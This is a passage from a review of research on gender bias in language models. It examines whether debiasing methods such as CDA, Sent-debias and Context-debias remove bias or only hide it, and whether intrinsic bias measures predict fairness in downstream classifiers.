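Tokpo and colleagues conclude from these results that debiasing methods can hide gender bias instead of removing it. The case is strongest for Sent-debias. LPBS fell by 60% on BERT-large and by nearly 80% on ALBERT-large, yet the probe still separated female from male stereotype words about as well as before. It also classified all the unseen gender words correctly, so the subtraction evidently left some gender information in the embeddings. This last result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the word list includes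 pairs such as "king" and "kings", and an unseen word may be the plural of one used in training.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had found the same thing in older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. They studied the method that Sent-debias extends, which subtracts one gender direction from every neutral word. They took the 2,500 words that leaned most female before debiasing and the 2,500 that leaned most male, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which way each word had leaned, and tested it on the other 4,000. It was right for 98.25% of the words before debiasing and 88.88% after. The subtraction changes how close a word is to "he" and "she" but has little effect on its distance from other words, so "nurse" remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

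The classifier in that experiment learned from stereotype words and could have succeeded only because such words resemble one another. The 2023 probe learned only from gender words, so when it labels "nurse" female, the embedding of "nurse" must still resemble those of words like "she" in some respect. That resemblance is closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype.

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) helps explain how bias can remain after debiasing. In three sets of fixed word embeddings, removing the main gender direction eliminated most of the direct bias, the part that lies along that direction. The associations measured by WEAT, the test SEAT is based on, were spread over several further dimensions and remained. A method that subtracts only one or a few directions would probably leave them behind.

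CDA fits the description on BERT-large, where LPBS fell by two thirds but the probe's accuracy fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. On ALBERT-large the accuracy fell to 0.63, which looks more like partial removal. Context-debias lowered accuracy the most on BERT-large and as much as CDA on ALBERT-large. However, Tokpo and colleagues took the probe's word lists from Kaneko and Bollegala, so they tested Context-debias on the kind of words it had been trained to neutralise, and it might do worse on others.

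### How far to trust the probe

Tokpo and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal accuracy, but their printed lists contain 21 female stereotype words and 32 male ones, two of which appear twice. A probe that always predicted "male" would be right for about 60% of the words, close to the 0.62 and 0.63 for Context-debias, though the exact figure depends on how often each word occurs in the sentences. Averaging the accuracy on female words with the accuracy on male words would have avoided this problem. "Maid" is on both the stereotype list and the list of gender words, so the probe may have been tested on a word it was trained on.

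First names may also leak gender information into the embeddings. Tokpo and colleagues excluded sentences with gender words, but their printed lists of such words contain no first names, so a sentence such as "Mary worked as a nurse" could pass the filter. BERT's embedding of "nurse" depends on the whole sentence and may reflect Mary's gender, which is information about Mary, not a stereotype about nurses.

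The p-values from the significance test do not measure how much bias is left. Tokpo and colleagues divided the stereotype words into two random groups 100 times, computed the probe's accuracy for each division, and used a t-test to compare the average with the real accuracy. The p-values range from about 10⁻⁴⁸ to 10⁻⁹⁵, but they shrink as more divisions are added, so 10,000 divisions would have given far smaller p-values for the same embeddings.

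The p-values can be converted into a more informative figure, the distance between the real accuracy and the random average in standard deviations of the random accuracies. With 100 divisions, this distance is one tenth of the t-statistic. For Context-debias on BERT-large, the p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵¹ corresponds to a t of about 30 and a distance of about three standard deviations, compared with about five for the original model. If the random accuracies follow a bell curve, roughly one random division in 700 would do as well by luck at three standard deviations. That is good evidence that some of the stereotype remains, though far weaker than the p-value suggests.

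### Whether a classifier uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that an embedding contains information, but a classifier trained for another purpose may not use it. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) points out that debiasing a representation helps only if that representation influences what the model does. The paper found such an influence in the older type of language model it examined, where changing the gender information in the input embeddings also changed the bias in a later task.

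In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) debiased the fine-tuning data and then examined how the embeddings had changed. Their probe measures how much the embeddings help to compress a list of gender labels. Higher values mean that gender is easier to extract. They preferred this measure to accuracy, which can be misleading if a probe memorises its examples.

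They used RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies. They measured extrinsic bias as the gap between women and men in the share of correctly recognised cases, and correlated this gap with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.76 with the ordinary data. It fell to 0.32 when they discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men. Gender was still almost as easy to extract from the embeddings (3.57, against 4.12 before), so the classifier had largely stopped using gender information that the embeddings still contained. When they left RoBERTa's embeddings unchanged and trained only the final layer on the balanced data, the correlation was 0.15.

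Orgad and colleagues then froze the model they had fine-tuned on balanced data and retrained its last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation went back up to 0.70. By contrast, deleting names and gender words from the training data made gender much harder to extract (1.70) but lowered the correlation only to 0.70, and retraining the last layer barely changed the correlation.

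Even this kind of probe can pick up information that the model hasn't learned. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the fine-tuned model, probably because the biographies contain pronouns, which leave a trace in any embedding computed from the text. The same caution applies to newer models. In their 2026 study *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of models from BERT to Llama and DeepSeek. The classifiers recovered the gender of the person in a biography almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00 out of 1, but the gender labels came from the pronouns. On two collections of hate speech, where the classifiers had to identify a wider range of targeted groups, no family of models scored above 0.31. Schröder and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels are part of the reason.

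## Whether debiasing the language model makes its classifiers fairer

Debiasing a language model would be worthwhile if it made classifiers fairer, even if the model still contained gender information. To test whether it does, Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and ALBERT-large on two tasks, using the original version of each model and the versions debiased with CDA, Context-debias and Sent-debias.

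The first task was to predict a person's occupation from a biography in the Bias-in-Bios dataset. The researchers kept 14 occupations, the seven with the largest share of women and the seven with the largest share of men. The second task was to recognise toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, which comes from the online platform Civil Comments. Each comment has a score for toxicity and scores for the perceived gender of the people it targets. The researchers labelled comments with a toxicity score above 0.5 as toxic and those with a score of exactly zero as harmless, and excluded the rest.

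They also prepared three versions of the labelled data. The first was the original. The second used attribute scrubbing, which deletes gender words and names. Bias-in-Bios comes with a scrubbed version, but its list of deleted words is short, so they extended the list. They warn that deletion can leave ungrammatical text unlike anything the model saw in pretraining. The third version used attribute swapping, which applies CDA to the labelled data, swapping names as well as gender words and keeping the label unchanged.

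Two models, four versions of each and three kinds of data make 24 combinations per task. The researchers ran each combination ten times, each time holding out a different part of the data for testing.

### Two measures of extrinsic bias

The true positive rate difference (TPRD) is the gap between two groups in the share of true cases that the classifier recognises. For surgeons, it is

TPRD = P(recognised | surgeon, man) − P(recognised | surgeon, woman)

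The counterfactual fairness score (CF) compares each text with a copy in which the gender words are swapped. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to a label,

CF = average of |p(text) − p(swapped text)|

If a classifier recognises 84 of 100 male surgeons and 70 of 100 female ones, its TPRD is 0.14. If it gives one biography a 0.80 probability of being a surgeon's when the text uses "he" and 0.74 when it uses "she", and gives another biography 0.50 and 0.54, the differences are 0.06 and 0.04. CF for these two texts is the average, 0.05.

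The measures can disagree because TPRD compares results for different people, while CF compares results for the same text with its gendered words swapped. For example, a classifier might ignore "he" and "she" but treat any mention of a children's hospital as a sign that the person is a nurse. Its CF would be perfect, but if female surgeons are more likely than male surgeons to work in children's hospitals, it would still overlook a larger share of the women.

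### Results for occupations

The table gives the results for BERT-large on Bias-in-Bios. Lower is better throughout, and the margins on TPRD are 0.02 or 0.03.

| | TPRD, original data | TPRD, scrubbed | TPRD, swapped | CF, original data | CF, scrubbed | CF, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
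| CDA | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Debiasing the model had almost no effect on TPRD. With the original data, none of the three methods changed it by more than 0.005, and Context-debias made it worse. The results for ALBERT-large were similar, with a TPRD of 0.138 for the original model and between 0.137 and 0.145 for the debiased ones. Accuracy did not drop either. For BERT-large, it stayed between 98.0% and 98.4% for both women and men in every combination.

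Tokpo and colleagues conclude that changing the labelled data, by contrast, "significantly improves downstream fairness". Their TPRD figures for this task are too uncertain to show that. Swapping lowered TPRD from 0.135 ± 0.03 to 0.122 ± 0.02, a drop of 0.013, which is smaller than either margin, and they report no significance test for the classifiers. If the margins are standard deviations over the ten runs, the drop has a standard error of about 0.011.

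The consistency of the effect is better evidence than its size. Swapping lowered TPRD in all 16 comparisons, which cover four versions of each model on both tasks. These comparisons are not independent because they share data, but debiasing the model without changing the data lowered TPRD in only four of 12 comparisons.

CF improved far more, from 0.051 to 0.008 with swapping, 0.007 with Sent-debias and 0.003 with both. Some of this improvement is expected, because swapping trains the classifier on the change that CF measures, with every biography appearing in both versions under the same label. Sent-debias edits the sentence embedding just before the classifier uses it, and the researchers concede that this does not entirely fit the notion of an intrinsic method. CDA and Context-debias, which do change the pretrained model itself, left CF at 0.047 and 0.051.

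After swapping, exchanging the gender words in a biography changes the classifier's output by less than one percentage point on average, yet the gap between women and men is still 0.122. Most of that gap must therefore come from something other than gender words and names, probably other differences between women's and men's biographies, so no method that works only on gender words can be expected to remove it.

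### Results for toxic comments

On Jigsaw, TPRD is the difference between the share of toxic comments the classifier catches when they are about women and the share it catches when they are about men. The original BERT-large had a TPRD of 0.044 and a CF of 0.116. Sent-debias worsened TPRD to 0.074 but improved CF to 0.069, so a developer who looked only at CF would have thought it had succeeded. Swapping improved TPRD to 0.027 and CF to 0.010.

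BERT-large's lowest TPRD on this task was 0.014, for Context-debias with scrubbed data. But that classifier's accuracy on comments about women fell from about 0.90 to 0.70, with a margin of 0.22, so it probably failed completely in some of the ten runs. A classifier that calls every comment toxic has a TPRD of zero, because it catches all the toxic comments about women and all those about men. The same problem occurs with ALBERT-large, where the lowest TPRD, 0.011 for Sent-debias with scrubbed data, comes with an accuracy of 0.69 on comments about women.

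The largest gender gap on Jigsaw is in false alarms, which the researchers list in their tables but hardly discuss. With the original BERT-large, the share of harmless comments that the classifier flagged as toxic differed between the genders by 0.118 ± 0.04. Swapping reduced this difference to 0.065 ± 0.02, and swapping with CDA reduced it to 0.038 ± 0.02, a drop from the original value that is well outside the margins.

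### Whether to combine methods

Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining intrinsic debiasing with other interventions, such as changes to the labelled data. Their results support changing the data, but it is less clear that debiasing the model adds anything.

On Bias-in-Bios, CDA with swapping gave the best TPRD for both models (0.116 and 0.115), slightly better than swapping alone (0.122 and 0.121). On Jigsaw, adding CDA to swapping barely changed the result for BERT-large (0.026 instead of 0.027) and slightly worsened it for ALBERT-large (0.042 instead of 0.037). The gap in false alarms is the best evidence for the combination, but only with BERT-large. With ALBERT-large, swapping alone reduced the gap to 0.029, while the combination left it at 0.038.

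### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour in the adapted model. They too found that debiasing a pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that careful selection of the fine-tuning data is more promising. However, they also found that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had no effect on a pretrained model, so some of its bias persisted. Tokpo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but object that Steed's team evaluated Sent-debias with LPBS, a measure that can overstate the method's effect.

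Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that debiasing does carry over, but they debiased at a different stage. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset, with a penalty if a second classifier could predict gender from the embeddings. Then they discarded the classification layer and fine-tuned the model again on other data without debiasing.

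For one test they split Bias-in-Bios into two halves. A classifier trained only on the second half had an average gap of 13.8 percentage points between women and men in the share of cases it recognised correctly. Debiased training on the first half reduced the gap to 12.0, but ordinary training on the first half also reduced it, to 12.6. The debiasing itself therefore accounts for only 0.6 points, and the 12.0 and 12.6 figures each have a margin of 0.5. Debiasing during training on the second half reduced the gap much further, to 9.6.

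The effect was weaker still when the task changed. Jin and colleagues moved a model from biographies to pronoun resolution and measured how much better it did on sentences that fit a gender stereotype than on sentences that contradict one. The difference was 8.0 points with no first stage, 10.5 after an ordinary first stage and 9.3 after a debiased one. Debiasing reversed only part of the increase from the first stage, so skipping that stage would have left less bias.

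The study's strongest results concern hate speech, where classifiers tend to wrongly flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. On one dataset, a score for how unevenly these errors affect different groups dropped from 21.5 to 10.0, compared with 17.7 after ordinary first-stage training. The study shows that a correction learned on a labelled task can survive further training on a similar task. CDA and Context-debias instead correct general word associations before the model has learned any task, so the study conflicts less with the others than its conclusion suggests.

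### Different words, different data

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues checked whether models with more intrinsic bias also have more extrinsic bias. They tested several tasks and languages, using older word embeddings and WEAT, the forerunner of SEAT. Correlations were positive only in very restricted settings and were often absent or negative. They advised researchers not to rely on tests like WEAT to measure bias in models.

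Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words in the WEAT lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with lists taken from the task data, so that both measurements concerned the same bias. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronoun resolution, but still weak or absent for hate speech detection. Even where the correlation was high, a WEAT score of zero corresponded to a performance difference of about 0.1 between the two kinds of sentence in the pronoun test, so an embedding with no measured intrinsic bias can still produce a biased system.

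The choice of dataset matters as much. Earlier research had found a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and extrinsic bias when both were computed on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed the intrinsic measure on WinoBias instead, a set of test sentences about pronouns and occupations, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). One explanation is that an intrinsic measure computed on the task data reflects properties of those data as well as of the model. In the 2023 experiment, SEAT and LPBS were unrelated to the biographies or comments, so these two studies would lead one to expect a weak link.

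Researchers also disagree about what a fair system is. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, asked whether a model works equally well for women and men as users. They compared the words that 13 models predicted in a blank with the words that women and men had filled in themselves, and found no correlation between this kind of fairness and LPBS or two versions of WEAT. RoBERTa-base, for instance, was among the most biased models on LPBS but matched both groups' answers almost equally well. They published the direction of each correlation but not its size, so readers cannot tell how weak the links were.

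Cabello and colleagues explain their result with a thought experiment. Suppose southerners often use the word "northern" in complaints and northerners never use it. A model will associate "northern" with negative opinions. Removing that association changes how well the model handles texts by southerners, but not texts by northerners. Debiasing a word helps the group it names only if that group uses the word more often or differently than others do. Cabello and colleagues point out that their result does not apply to systems that process texts about women and men, the kind the 2023 study tested.

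### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Users of larger models often adapt them with a prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied prompting in Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models WinoBias sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this once by comparing the model's next-word probabilities and once by prompting it for an answer. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model.

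This link is much stronger than researchers had found after fine-tuning, but the two measurements were also much more alike, since both used the same parameters, sentences and score. The correlation concerns the pattern of bias across occupations, not the amount. For the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a prompt, but the same occupations remained the most biased. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. They tried to break the link with debiasing prompts, but none worked consistently across models and tasks.

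### Debiasing newer models before fine-tuning

A more direct test is to debias a large model, fine-tune it and compare it with the same model fine-tuned without debiasing. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025, revised 2026). To debias the models, they trained them on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, and penalised any difference between the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". For Llama, the average difference fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

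They then fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income or credit risk from personal records written out as text. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons. For income prediction, the gap in equalized odds, which compares the error rates of women and men, fell from 0.399 to 0.362 for Phi and from 0.315 to 0.280 for Gemma. Three of the four exceptions were on German Credit, the smallest dataset, where Llama's gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240. In one passage, Arzaghi and colleagues call the gains significant on all three fairness measures, but only two were significant in their own tests (p = 0.019 for each, and 0.089 for the third).

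Attribute swapping, which they call CDA, often added to the gain from debiasing. The clearest case is a simpler set-up in which Llama only supplied embeddings to a separate classifier. The gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier predicted to be employed fell from 0.084 to 0.071 with debiasing, 0.080 with swapping and 0.014 with both. This is better evidence for combining methods than the 2023 study provided, although the combination did not always help. For Llama fine-tuned on German Credit, swapping alone reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.079, but with both methods it was 0.193.

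Several differences from the 2023 experiment could explain the better results. The debiasing questions and the tasks were both about money and work. The records state a person's sex, so a stereotype attached to the words "women" and "men" can affect the prediction directly, whereas much of the gap on Bias-in-Bios seems to come from other parts of the text. Arzaghi's team also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the debiased ones unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite them. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. They also chose the training stage with the highest accuracy on the test data, which makes the accuracy figures somewhat optimistic.

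The question remains open for current models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) again reports a mismatch between a model's associations and its decisions, and describes bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements". Delobelle's later work with Hartmann, Berendt and others measures the finished system directly. Their auditing method, BAFA, estimates a chosen fairness measure for a model that auditors can only query, and selects queries to reduce the number needed.
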